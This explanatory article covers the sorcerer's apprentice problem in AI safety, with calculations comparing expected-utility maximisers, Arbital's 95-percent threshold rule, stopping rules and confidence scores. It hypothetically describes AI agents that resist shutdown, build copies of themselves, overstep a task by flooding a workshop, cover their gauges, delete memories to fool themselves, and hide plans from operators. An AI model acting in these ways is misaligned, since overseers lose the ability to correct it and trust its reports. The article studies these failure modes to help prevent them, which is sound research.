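# Telling an AI to stop at 95 percent confidence: a proposed fix for the sorcerer's apprentice problem

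## The broom that floods the workshop

In AI safety theory, the sorcerer's apprentice problem concerns an AI system that is given a small job and keeps working long after a person would have stopped, because more work always makes success slightly more certain. Researchers usually explain it with the story of an enchanted broom that floods a workshop while filling a single cauldron. One proposed remedy is to let the system accept any plan that is at least 95 percent likely to succeed, instead of having it search for the plan most likely to succeed.

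The story comes from "Der Zauberlehrling", a ballad Goethe wrote in 1797 about an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water but does not know the spell to stop it. Most people know it from Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940), in which Mickey Mouse, as the apprentice, puts on the sorcerer's hat, brings a broom to life, orders it to fill a cauldron and falls asleep. The broom keeps pouring after the cauldron is full, and the workshop floods. Mickey splinters the broom with an axe, but every splinter becomes a new broom that carries more water, and the flood ends only when the sorcerer returns and undoes the spell. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) was early to apply the fable to automation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he set it beside the case of a war-gaming machine whose rules for victory do not match what its owners want.

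### The story as a program

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recast the spell as a computer program in a talk at Stanford University in May 2016. MIRI is a non-profit that works to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, presented his own version at Google in 2017.

The program needs a few terms from decision theory. A *plan* is a course of action open to the agent: carry one bucket, carry fifty, build a second broom. A *utility* is a score for an outcome, that is, for how the world turns out. Yudkowsky (2016), in *AI Alignment*, the slides of the Stanford talk, gave his robot a utility of two lines:

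U = 1 if the cauldron is full
U = 0 if the cauldron is empty

No agent can pick an outcome directly. It picks a plan, and the plan may turn out in several ways, so the agent needs a score for plans as well. That score is the *expected utility*: the average score of the plan's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With only the scores 1 and 0 the sum is short. For a plan *a*,

E[U | *a*] = 1 × P(full | *a*) + 0 × P(empty | *a*) = P(full | *a*)

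A plan with a 70 percent chance of filling the cauldron has an expected utility of 0.7. A *maximiser* is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected utility it can find. For this broom, maximising expected utility means making a full cauldron as likely as possible.

The words "it can find" matter, because no real machine could examine every possible plan. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of the Google talk, Soares called the procedure "sorta-argmax", in which the program searches for as long as its resources allow and outputs the best plan it has found. Limiting the search this way does not make the broom any more moderate, because it still ranks every plan it finds by the same number, and a faster computer or a better search will find plans that rank higher.

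MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of the Stanford talk, gives Yudkowsky's reason for thinking of an advanced AI as a maximiser. Suppose a person would rather be in San Francisco than in Berkeley, rather in San Jose than in San Francisco, and rather in Berkeley than in San Jose. That person will pay for one car ride after another and end up where they began. Yudkowsky argued that an agent free of every such self-defeating pattern behaves as if it had consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function, whatever its code looks like. The argument applies to agents far more advanced than those of 2016, and it does not show that any particular AI contains a score for cauldrons. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that a cartoon is no evidence about machines. He claimed that the broom's behaviour follows from the two-line utility function once a capable enough agent maximises it.

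### Two difficulties

Yudkowsky and Soares each found two faults in the program. People often treat them as a single fault, but a fixed confidence level addresses only one of them.

The first fault is that the score counts only the cauldron, while Mickey also cares about the floor and much else he would never think to mention. In his slides, Yudkowsky began a fuller list: 1 for a full cauldron, −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000 if someone gets killed, "and a whole lot more". (Soares raised the penalty for a death to a million.) If the broom could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, the omissions would do no harm, because both the short score and the long one rank a full cauldron higher. The rankings differ once the broom has other options, such as pouring bucket after bucket into a cauldron that is already full.

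In the notes to his talk *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general statement of the point. When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. Russell likened this to the genie in the lamp, King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice. In the apprentice's case, the neglected variable is the depth of water on the workshop floor.

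The second fault is the instruction to maximise. A 99.99 percent chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected utility than a 99.9 percent chance, so the broom must prefer the plan that offers it, whatever else that plan involves. In MIRI's transcript, Soares says that a broom that is 99.9 percent sure of success and has resources to spare will always look for a way to use them to raise that probability slightly. Yudkowsky imagined an extreme case, in which a robot with galactic-scale technology dumps enormous volumes of water on the cauldron for a tiny gain in probability.

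A small calculation with the numbers from the slides shows how the faults combine. Suppose one plan fills the cauldron carefully, keeps the floor dry and succeeds with probability 0.99, while another floods the room and succeeds with probability 0.9999. The broom scores each plan by its probability of success, so it floods the room. By Mickey's longer list, the careful plan is worth 0.99 and the flood 0.9999 − 10, or about −9. The broom chooses the flood because the first fault means nothing counts against it and the second gives it an advantage of less than one hundredth of a point.

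Either fault would be less of a problem alone. A broom with Mickey's complete list of values could safely keep maximising, because extra buckets would lower its score. If the score were incomplete but the broom had some reason to stop early, it might stop before it reached the harmful plans. Soares connected the two faults by saying that maximisation makes the goal open-ended, so that even small errors in the score "will blow up". Since nobody knows how to write the complete list, much of the interest has gone to the second fault.

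### Why the broom is never certain

The second fault remains even though the score cannot go above 1 and the broom reaches 1 when the cauldron is full, which would seem to leave nothing more to gain. *Task (AI goal)*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, shows this in detail under assumptions that favor the broom. The job concerns one cauldron, Mickey sets a deadline of one o'clock, and the cauldron counts as full at 90 percent of its capacity, so the broom need not add the last drops. The highest possible utility is 1, and a modest amount of work seems enough to reach it.

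When the broom looks into the cauldron and sees water, its evidence that the cauldron is full is a camera image and a memory of having poured. The camera may be faulty, or a memory chip may have corrupted the record. Both are unlikely, but a competent reasoner gives them some probability, so the broom's credence that the cauldron is full (the probability it assigns to that statement) is below 1. Soares added that the cauldron might have a leak, or that "full" might turn out to mean slightly above the brim. In an interview, Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”*, he pointed out that an overflowing workshop is a very good way to be extra confident that the cauldron is full and stays full.

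Statisticians call this principle Cromwell's rule, under which a reasoner should assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to logical falsehoods and truths. Dennis Lindley named it after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. The rule matters in practice because, under Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a credence of exactly 1 stays at 1 whatever happens next. A broom with a credence of 1 that the cauldron was full could watch it drain through a crack and remain certain that it was full. So a designer cannot fix the broom by letting it become completely certain, at least not without making it unable to notice failure.

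Now suppose that the broom's credence is 0.99 after the first filling, and that each further bucket or check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Extra steps | Credence that the cauldron is full | Remaining doubt | Gain from the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |

After *n* extra steps the credence is 1 − 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ, and one more step would add 0.009 × 0.1ⁿ. This gain shrinks quickly but is above zero for every *n*, while stopping adds exactly zero. The utility doesn't count effort, water, time or the state of the floor, so nothing offsets the gain and the broom always takes another step. The gains from the endless series of steps total 0.01, so the broom will use everything it has to raise its credence by a single percentage point.

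A human apprentice could also gain 0.0009 by continuing to work, but he goes home because fatigue and the other uses for his time soon outweigh that gain. Designers could include such drawbacks in the score, and researchers have proposed penalties for effort and side effects, but the two-line utility function has none.

The steady nine tenths in the example is a simplification. Looking again through the same faulty camera would remove very little doubt, so after a few looks the broom would do better to add a second camera, then a second broom to cross-check the first, then a guard on the cauldron. The argument holds as long as some available action raises the broom's credence at all. Once the easy doubts are gone, the actions that still help are likely to become more elaborate, which is why Arbital describes the broom's options as an endless series of policies, each better than the last by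 the broom's measure and each requiring more effort. The broom can follow that series only as far as its abilities allow.

The broom could keep pouring even on a real computer, which stores numbers with limited precision. In the common format with about sixteen significant digits, the credence in the table would round to exactly 1 after fifteen extra steps. But a program could store the doubt instead of the credence, and the same format can hold 0.00000000000000001. Even if the credence did round to 1, the broom would only become indifferent between stopping and pouring, at a point that nobody chose.

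### Caps, exact orders and off switches

The tempting reply is mistaken because the cap applies to outcomes, and the broom chooses among plans. A utility that gave one point for every bucket would plainly reward overfilling, but Soares stressed that the broom's utility is nothing like that. No outcome scores above 1. But a plan's score is a probability that never reaches 1, so there is always room for a better plan.

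Ordering *exactly one* full cauldron does not help, for the same reason. Let the utility be 1 if exactly one cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. The broom now has a reason not to fill a second cauldron, but it still cannot be certain that exactly one is full. It may have miscounted, or a dripping pipe may have filled another cauldron in the cellar. It can raise the probability of success by counting again, searching the cellar, and keeping everyone else away from the well, so there is still no limit to the effort it will spend.

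The deadline also fails, though less obviously. It determines which events count towards the score, but the broom can still use everything within reach before one o'clock.

In the film, Mickey tries to stop the broom with an axe, and the number of brooms goes up. Yudkowsky explains this without assuming an instinct for survival or reproduction. Several brooms make a full cauldron more likely than one does, since the others can carry on if something happens to the first, so a maximiser will build them if it can. In MIRI's transcript, Soares makes the matching point about shutdown: a broom able to foresee that being switched off would lower its expected score has an incentive to prevent it. He and Yudkowsky also considered a utility function that changes when Mickey presses a suspend button, so that a suspended broom then scores 1. The broom will try to get Mickey to press the button if suspension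 is the easier way to score, and try to stop him if filling the cauldron is easier. Adding an off switch is therefore a poor substitute for giving the broom a goal it can finish.

### A job that can be finished

Soares described Mickey as wanting a broom that would be resourceful within sensible limits and would "not try too hard", even with plenty of computing power and water at hand. Yudkowsky was already working on this idea before the Stanford talk. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), first dated 15 March, listed research problems around an AI that could paint all cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars.

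The technical name for such a goal is a *task*. Arbital defines it as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by optimising a limited part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. Soares's slides *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, adapted from Yudkowsky's, list four limits: space, time, effort, and "fulfillability", meaning that the goal can be fully met. "Make as many paperclips as possible" has none of these limits. It covers all of space and all future time, and one more paperclip is always better.

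The broom's goal is a more instructive failure because it is nearly a task. It is limited in space to one cauldron and in time to one o'clock, and its utility has a highest value, but it doesn't limit effort. Because the broom maximises expected utility, it can approach the highest value but never reach it, so the goal is not fulfillable in the sense that governs what the broom does. The phrase "as fully as possible" matters in the definition because an agent can stop after limited effort on any goal if it is content to do badly by its own measure. With a task, the agent can do as well as possible by that measure with limited effort.

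The definition also has to apply to every part of the system. A system with a fully limited main goal could still contain a subprocess with an unlimited one, such as Arbital's example of a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. In his slides, Soares therefore reserves the name "Task AGI" (AGI being artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities or better) for a system in which no optimising part has an open-ended goal.

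Tasks are attractive partly because they would make other precautions possible. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* observes that a system with limited jobs need not be as powerful as its makers can make it, and that it can ask its user questions before and during the work. Its makers would also have less to specify. Explaining to a machine that it should cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but it may well be easier than explaining everything that people value. The same article warns that people who can give a powerful system any order they like may give it bad ones.

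The broom needs a way of choosing plans under which no plan rates higher than one that pours a limited amount of water. Lowering the standard for a full cauldron does not provide one, since Arbital's broom had only to reach 90 percent of capacity and still flooded the workshop. The broom keeps pouring because it can always become more certain that the cauldron is full enough. If 95 percent confidence were enough, and 99.99 percent were no better, the broom would have no reason to pour the thousandth bucket. Would that make filling the cauldron a task?

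## The rule that accepts any plan at least 95 percent likely to succeed

Arbital answers with a cautious yes. In *Task (AI goal)*, the article that gives the broom its one o'clock deadline, the utility stays the same: 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by the deadline, and 0 if it is not. Only the broom's way of choosing changes. It no longer looks for the plan with the highest expected utility. Any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 is acceptable, and no acceptable plan is preferred to another. In symbols, under this *threshold rule*,

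*a* is acceptable if P(cauldron at least 90% full by one o'clock | *a*) ≥ 0.95

The article is part of a collection that Yudkowsky, Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others wrote from about 2015 to 2017, according to *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a post introducing the collection on the forum LessWrong.

An outcome counts as success if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full, and a plan is good enough if it has at least a 95 percent chance of success. A plan that is certain to leave the cauldron 85 percent full fails the rule because it has no chance of success. A plan that fills the cauldron to the brim but works only 94 times in 100 also fails. A plan that fills it to 91 percent and works 96 times in 100 passes. Arbital's article itself appears to mix up the two numbers once, writing 0.90 for the expected utility where its rule has 0.95.

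The idea of settling for a good enough option is older than AI safety. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the word *satisficing* in 1956 for the way people and animals choose. He argued that they seldom have the knowledge or computing power to find the best option, so they set an *aspiration level* and take an option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, might set an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without trying to forecast every offer of the coming year. The threshold rule would apply the same method to a machine that, unlike the people and animals Simon described, may be able to find the best option.

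The word "satisficing" has since also been applied to utility functions with only the scores 1 and 0, because no outcome can be better than satisfactory. The original broom had such a function and still flooded the workshop. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article about how an AI might do a task such as painting one car pink without pursuing tiny improvements, calls it "less naive" to set the satisfactory level on expected utility, as the threshold rule does. From here on, a *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level.

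### Why the series of better plans ends

The original broom had a highest score for outcomes but ranked its plans by a probability that could always rise. The threshold rule puts the ceiling on the plans themselves. It amounts to giving each plan a second score:

D(*a*) = 1 if P(full | *a*) ≥ 0.95
D(*a*) = 0 otherwise

Here "full" means at least 90 percent full by the deadline. A plan with a 0.96 chance of success gets D = 1, and so does a plan with a 0.9999 chance. The broom's credence still never reaches 1, but a modest plan already gets the highest possible score.

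According to Arbital's article on mild optimization, an agent has reason enough to use up all the energy in the universe if, for every outcome, there is another it prefers that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule) to bring about. Under the threshold rule, the agent has no reason to go beyond the first acceptable plan, because it doesn't prefer any other plan, however much energy that plan would use.

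The earlier example, in which the broom is 0.99 sure after the first filling and each extra step removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, shows how much work a given threshold requires. With a threshold of 0.95 the broom needs no extra steps at all. With 0.999 it needs one, and with 0.999999 it needs four. In general, for a threshold *t* of 0.99 or more, it needs the smallest whole number *n* for which

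0.01 × 0.1ⁿ ≤ 1 − *t*

This number is finite for every threshold below 1, but no number of steps is enough when the threshold is exactly 1. The AI can therefore stop at any threshold below 1, not just 95 percent, provided that some plan of limited effort can reach it.

Might the broom instead work endlessly to make sure that its plan really has a 95 percent chance? The rule gives it no reason to. Suppose that carrying water carefully succeeds 99 times in 100 if the bucket is sound and 90 times in 100 if it is cracked, and that the broom thinks the bucket is sound with probability two thirds. The plan's probability of success is then

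2/3 × 0.99 + 1/3 × 0.90 = 0.96

The 0.96 probability of success already includes the doubt about the bucket, so the plan is acceptable without an inspection. A real machine would have to estimate such probabilities roughly. The rule does not specify how much computing to use for this, so the designers would have to decide.

Arbital concludes that the goal now fits the definition of a task, because there seems to be no series of ever better plans that take ever more effort. It hedges this with "we think" and "so far as we know". The article reports finding no such series but doesn't prove that none exists. The conclusion is about the goal, not about how independent the machine is. A reader's comment under the article complains that "task AI" sounds like a system that cannot act on its own, when the proposal allows an autonomous one.

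### Four plans for one cauldron

Suppose the broom has found four plans. In the half-fill plan, it carries only half a cauldron of water, which works if the cauldron is already about half full, and there is an even chance of that. In the careful pour, it carries a full load and stops. In the pour-and-check plan, it also carries a full load, then takes a second look at the water level and tops up the cauldron if needed. In the last plan, it floods the workshop.

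| Plan | Probability of success | Maximiser | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-fill | 0.50 | ranks it fourth | not acceptable |
| Careful pour | 0.96 | ranks it third | acceptable |
| Pour and check | 0.99 | ranks it second | acceptable |
| Flood | 0.9999 | ranks it first and carries it out | acceptable |

The maximiser has to flood the workshop, while the satisficer may flood it or may just as well pour carefully and go back to its cupboard. The rule accepts three plans without ranking them, so something else must pick one, and what happens to Mickey depends heavily on what does the picking.

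Mickey loses little by allowing the less certain plans. If the broom chooses the careful pour over the flood, the chance of a full cauldron falls by 0.0399, which means about four more failures in a hundred jobs. For a job this trivial, keeping the floor dry is worth that loss of reliability, provided the broom does choose the careful pour.

The satisficer also responds differently to a better search. If a faster computer helps the maximiser find a fifth plan with a 0.99999 chance of success, it must abandon the fourth. The satisficer can still choose the careful pour, but its list of acceptable plans grows longer, and a more capable broom can add more drastic plans to it. The rule allows the broom to choose these drastic plans but never requires it to.

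### What else passes

Arbital's article on the broom acknowledges that the rule does not yet forbid excess effort. The broom no longer has a reason to flood the whole workshop, but a plan that does so still passes. The article on mild optimization makes the same point about a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of producing a pink car, and adds that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could probably pass the test by becoming a maximiser.

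Nothing that happens after one o'clock affects the score either. If the broom breaches a dam to fill the cauldron by noon, its plan is acceptable even if the water floods the valley at two. In Arbital's own example, the broom could go on to destroy the world after the deadline. Mickey would probably like the broom to finish and then do nothing, but the rule also accepts plans in which it does almost anything else afterward.

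The rule also governs only the broom's choice of plan, so some part of the broom may still have an unlimited goal. Suppose the designers told the part that estimates the water level to be as accurate as possible. Another camera would nearly always improve the estimate a little, so that part could keep filling the workshop with cameras long after the broom had an acceptable plan. Arbital points out that at many steps in a machine's thinking, taking the highest-ranking option is just as easy as taking a random good one.

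The extra optimisation may also be outside the machine. Arbital gives the example of a thermostat, which brings one part of the world to a chosen temperature. A broom that installed one would add a small optimiser to its surroundings without rewriting itself or building anything like a second broom. The boundary between harmless and dangerous equipment of this kind is hard to define.

For these reasons, the Arbital article proposes adding two properties to the limited goal. They are low impact, which means changing little of the world beyond what the job needs, and mild optimization, which means pursuing the goal without searching for extreme ways to do slightly better at it. Neither is enough alone, because an agent that only minimized its impact might take strange measures to remove the last trace of it, and one that only optimized mildly might find an easy plan that happened to cover galaxies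 with pink cars. An AI with both properties and a small, clearly achievable goal might, in the article's words, "just paint the damn car pink and then stop".

The threshold rule does make such additions easier. A maximiser will accept a lower chance of success in exchange for a drier floor only if its score gives the floor enough weight to make up for the lost probability. A satisficer with three acceptable plans can take floors into account when choosing among them, because all three meet its goal. The rule does not keep the workshop dry by itself, but this is a good reason to regard it as a start, which is how Arbital's article on tasks describes it.

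### When no safe plan reaches 95 percent

The table assumes an easy job. Suppose instead that the bucket leaks and the well is low, so that the careful pour succeeds with probability 0.85 and pour and check with probability 0.90. The broom can still flood the workshop by opening the sluice of a nearby millpond, with a 0.9999 chance of success. The flood is then the only plan that meets the 95 percent threshold, so the satisficer has to choose it, as the maximiser would.

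A threshold of 0.85 would have accepted both safer plans. Raising the threshold can therefore make the broom more dangerous, because on a hard job the plans that meet it may be the ones that use the most force. The trouble comes from fixing one number in advance when the chance of success depends on things Mickey may not know when he gives the order, such as the state of the well.

If the millpond is dry too, no plan reaches 95 percent, so the rule accepts none and its designers must decide what the broom does. It could do nothing, which is safe but wastes a 90 percent chance of a full cauldron. The rule rejects a plan with a 90 percent chance just as it rejects one with a 1 percent chance, which is a serious defect for many worthwhile jobs. A doctor who followed this rule would turn away people whom a treatment with a 60 percent chance might save. The broom could instead carry out its best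 plan, but then it becomes a maximiser whenever the job is hard.

In Simon's account, people lower their aspiration level when their search keeps failing, which suggests a compromise. Its effect on the broom depends largely on how the level falls. If it comes down from 0.95 in tiny steps until some plan passes, the first to pass is the one with the highest probability of success, so the broom has still maximised. If it drops straight to 0.85, the careful pour and the pour-and-check plan both pass, and the broom keeps some freedom to be moderate. Neither method helps while the millpond is full, because the flood meets the original threshold and the level never falls.

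The broom could also ask Mickey, but only if, as Arbital notes, it recognises that the situation is unclear. It can easily tell when no plan is acceptable, but if the flood is the only plan on the list, it has no reason to ask, because its rule accepts the flood. To make it ask in that case, the designers would need a separate test for drastic plans. Writing that test would be close to writing a full description of what Mickey cares about, which nobody knows how to do.

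The threshold can also be too low. At 0.95, the broom may accept a plan that fails one time in twenty, which hardly matters for filling a cauldron but would be alarming for an aircraft's landing gear. The utility also doesn't distinguish between ways of failing. The score is 0 whether the cauldron is empty at one o'clock or the whole workshop has burnt down. Two plans with a 0.96 chance of success are therefore equally acceptable, even if failure would do far more harm under one than the other.

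### Twenty cauldrons

Now suppose that Mickey wants twenty cauldrons filled. If he gives twenty separate orders, the broom may use a plan with a 0.95 chance of success for each. When the failures are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the probability that all twenty succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average one cauldron fails. A run of fourteen cauldrons is already more likely than not to include a failure.

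If he gives a single order for all twenty and sets the threshold at 0.95 for the whole job, each cauldron needs a probability *p* such that *p*²⁰ ≥ 0.95. That requires

*p* ≥ 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.997

so the doubt that the broom can tolerate about each cauldron falls from 5 percent to about a quarter of one percent. The broom in the earlier example is 0.99 sure of a cauldron after the first filling, and twenty such cauldrons give it only an 82 percent chance of complete success. To reach 95 percent it must take one extra step, which raises its credence to 0.999, on at least seventeen of them. For a thousand cauldrons the figure for each is about 0.99995. Every one of these jobs still has an end, but on a long job a seemingly relaxed 95 percent makes the broom very exacting about each part.

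The failures may not be independent, and the chance that every cauldron succeeds can then be higher or lower. If the only thing that can go wrong is a camera that misreads every cauldron alike, they all succeed or fail together, and a 95 percent chance for each gives a 95 percent chance for the whole job. If no two failures ever coincide, the twenty 5 percent chances add up to 100 percent, so one cauldron is certain to fail. A designer who does not know how the failures are related can divide the permitted 5 percent by twenty and require a probability of at least 0.9975 for each cauldron. The whole job then has at least a 95 percent chance of success, however the failures are related.

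The broom can reach the same figure with less effort. It uses plans with a 0.95 chance of success, someone checks each cauldron well before the deadline, and the broom tries once more wherever it failed. If the second attempt is as good as the first and independent of it, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Each cauldron then succeeds with probability 0.9975, and all twenty do so with probability 0.95. On average this takes one extra attempt in total, plus the inspections. But it works only if the inspections catch the failures, and a broom that checks its own work through a faulty camera may be 95 percent confident that an empty cauldron is full.

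## What it means for the AI to become confident

A user might shorten the 95 percent rule to "become 95 percent confident that the cauldron is full, then stop". A programmer could turn that sentence into at least three programs that behave differently.

| Program | What the broom does | What has to reach 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | Carries out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success | The forecast for the plan, before work starts |
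| Stopping rule | Works until its credence is at least 0.95, then stops | Its credence at that moment |
| Confidence score | Maximises expected utility, where utility is 1 if its credence is at least 0.95 at one o'clock and 0 otherwise | Its credence at the deadline |

Suppose the broom chooses the careful pour, which has a 0.96 chance of success, and then happens to see a water gauge that is right nine times in ten. The gauge reads "empty", and the broom's credence that the pour succeeded falls to about 0.73. The threshold rule required only a good forecast, so the broom may still stop unless its plan included a check. Under the stopping rule, it must go back to work. Under the confidence score, it must do whatever gives it the best chance of being confident at one o'clock.

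The confidence score brings the flood back. The expected utility of a plan *a* is now

E[U | *a*] = P(credence ≥ 0.95 at one o'clock | *a*)

The probability that the broom has become 95 percent confident also never quite reaches 1, so the broom can always raise it a little by adding a second gauge, copying its memory or locking the door. Because the 95 percent threshold is inside the utility function, it doesn't limit the broom's effort, just as "90 percent full" didn't limit the original broom's.

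### One look at the gauge

Let the broom start with a credence of 0.80. The gauge is right 90 percent of the time, whether the cauldron is full or empty. Bayes' theorem gives

P(reads "full") = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74
P(full | reads "full") = 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 0.973

P(reads "empty") = 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.26
P(full | reads "empty") = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

A "full" reading raises the broom's credence above 95 percent. But the average of the two possible credences, weighted by how likely each reading is, is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, the same credence the broom started with. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the general law that the average credence after seeing the evidence must equal the credence before. A reasoner who follows Bayes' theorem can therefore test a statement but cannot plan to persuade itself of it, because any chance that the test will raise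 its credence is balanced by a chance that the test will lower it.

The law applies to a fixed statement. Pouring a bucket changes the cauldron and makes success more likely, so it can and should raise the average credence.

Suppose the broom looks repeatedly without pouring, and each reading errs independently of the others. Its odds on "full" start at 4 to 1. Each "full" reading multiplies them by nine, and each "empty" reading divides them by nine. Since 95 percent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, the broom becomes confident as soon as "full" readings outnumber "empty" ones by one, which puts the odds at 36 to 1 and the credence at 0.973.

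| Most looks allowed | Chance of becoming 95 percent confident | Average credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.807 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.819 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.821 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0.822 | 0.80 |

A broom with the confidence score would look as often as it could, although looking adds no water. Looking improves its expected score because a credence of 0.973 scores as much as certainty, while 0.31 scores no worse than 0.94. But however good the gauge, looking cannot raise the probability of reaching 0.95 above about 0.84. If the broom reaches at least 0.95 with probability *q*, its average credence is at least 0.95*q*. That average is 0.80, so *q* can be at most 0.80/0.95. To exceed this limit, the broom must add water or cheat.

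Once the same broom is confident, it has a reason to stop looking at the gauge. At a credence of 0.96, one more look has a 13 percent chance of reading "empty" and lowering the credence to 0.73. If one o'clock is near, the broom scores better by covering the gauge and keeping away anyone who might mention a leak. Under the threshold rule, it has no reason to do this, because its score doesn't depend on what it will later believe.

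### When 95 percent confident means right 95 times in 100

Statisticians often criticize *optional stopping*, in which an experimenter keeps collecting data until the result looks good, because it can make a false result look impressive. The stopping rule looks open to the same complaint, since a broom that stops as soon as it is confident might also be misled.

An honest Bayesian broom can keep checking until it is confident without making its 95 percent threshold unreliable. Take a thousand jobs like the one above, with 800 full cauldrons and 200 empty ones. With unlimited looks, the broom eventually becomes confident that all 800 full cauldrons are full, but misleading readings also make it confident about some 22 of the empty ones. It is therefore right in 800 of the 822 cases in which it stops, or 97.3 percent. In general, its credence is at least 0.95 whenever it stops, so by its own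 probabilities it is right in at least 95 percent of those cases. In the other 178 jobs it never stops checking, so it also needs a deadline or a supply of water to fill the cauldron.

Simulations support this. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) describes 40,000 simulated experiments by Rouder, who stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations at most. The stated odds matched the actual frequencies as well as they had without early stopping. The 2017 paper accepts this result for some kinds of prior (the probabilities a reasoner starts with) but rejects it for others. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) shows that the match is guaranteed for any stopping time when one averages over the prior, though a prior may not fully reflect what anyone believes.

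For the broom, then, the promise of 95 percent is only as good as its starting credence and its opinion of the gauge. Suppose it believes that the gauge is right 90 percent of the time when the true figure is 60. After one "full" reading it stops with a credence of 0.973, but the cauldron is full in only

0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40) ≈ 0.857

of such cases. It is wrong one time in seven while admitting to less than 3 percent doubt. Treating repeated looks through one faulty camera as independent would mislead it in a similar way. Nothing in the rule corrects such errors, so the calibration of a real system is something its makers have to measure.

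The stopping rule also does not specify how the broom chooses its actions before it stops. If it fills the cauldron in some ordinary way and checks its credence only to decide whether to continue, it has no motive to interfere with that credence. But if it picks the actions most likely to bring its credence to 0.95, it is maximising its own confidence again.

### A picture taped to the lens

If the broom tapes a picture of a full cauldron over its camera and remembers doing so, its credence that the cauldron is full stays at 0.80. The camera will now show a full cauldron whether or not the real one is full, so the image is no evidence.

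Suppose the broom also deletes its memory of the tape. An hour later it sees a full cauldron, mistakes the image for an ordinary reading, and becomes 97.3 percent confident. It could predict this almost with certainty before starting, whereas if it looked honestly, it would have at most a 0.84 chance of becoming confident. The probability that the cauldron is full is still 0.80. A false memory of ten extra buckets would also work, as would a second broom, built with a credence of 0.99, that takes over the job. The law of conserved evidence does not rule out these tricks, because the later credence leaves out something the earlier broom knew.

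Before acting, and with its memory intact, the broom estimates a 0.80 probability that the plan will leave the cauldron full. This is below the 0.95 threshold, so the broom rejects the tape. Memory can also fail without any scheming. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that theoretical models usually give an agent a perfect record of its past, while a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can alter it.

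A year earlier, Ring and Orseau had asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) which agents would deceive themselves if they could. They modelled their agents on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learner that no computer could run. They placed a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace its incoming observations with any others, but at first the box passes everything through unchanged.

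A reinforcement-learning agent, which seeks a reward that arrives as part of its observations, can set the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let *p* be the agent's probability that such a box exists and *r* the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. So the agent uses the box once

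*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

For *r* = 0.8, that means a probability above 0.83. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the required confidence in the box.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is closer to the broom. It scores 1 when it reaches its goal, which it judges from observations alone, and each step of delay halves the value. If the agent gives the box probability *p*, and needs two steps to fake the sight of a full cauldron but five to fill one, then using the box is worth *p*/4 and filling the cauldron is worth 1/32. The agent therefore uses the box when *p* is above 1/8. A prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, to feed itself observations that it can easily predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", and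 not all have full proofs.

A goal judged from observations is easier to cheat than a confidence score. The goal-seeking agent can remember the box, because its score depends on the picture and not on what it believes about the picture. A broom scored on its own confidence must also believe the picture, which is why it needed to forget the tape.

Once an agent is using the box, losing its code is all that could still lower its score. Ring and Orseau argue that when the environment can rewrite that code, a reward-seeking agent may therefore come to behave like one whose only aim is survival. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to people, arguing that an agent that expects to overwrite its own reward has reason to hide the plan from its operators and to prevent them from switching it off. A broom scored on its confidence at one o'clock would have this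 motive to protect itself only until then, while a broom scored on being confident at every moment would keep it.

### Scoring the world instead of the picture

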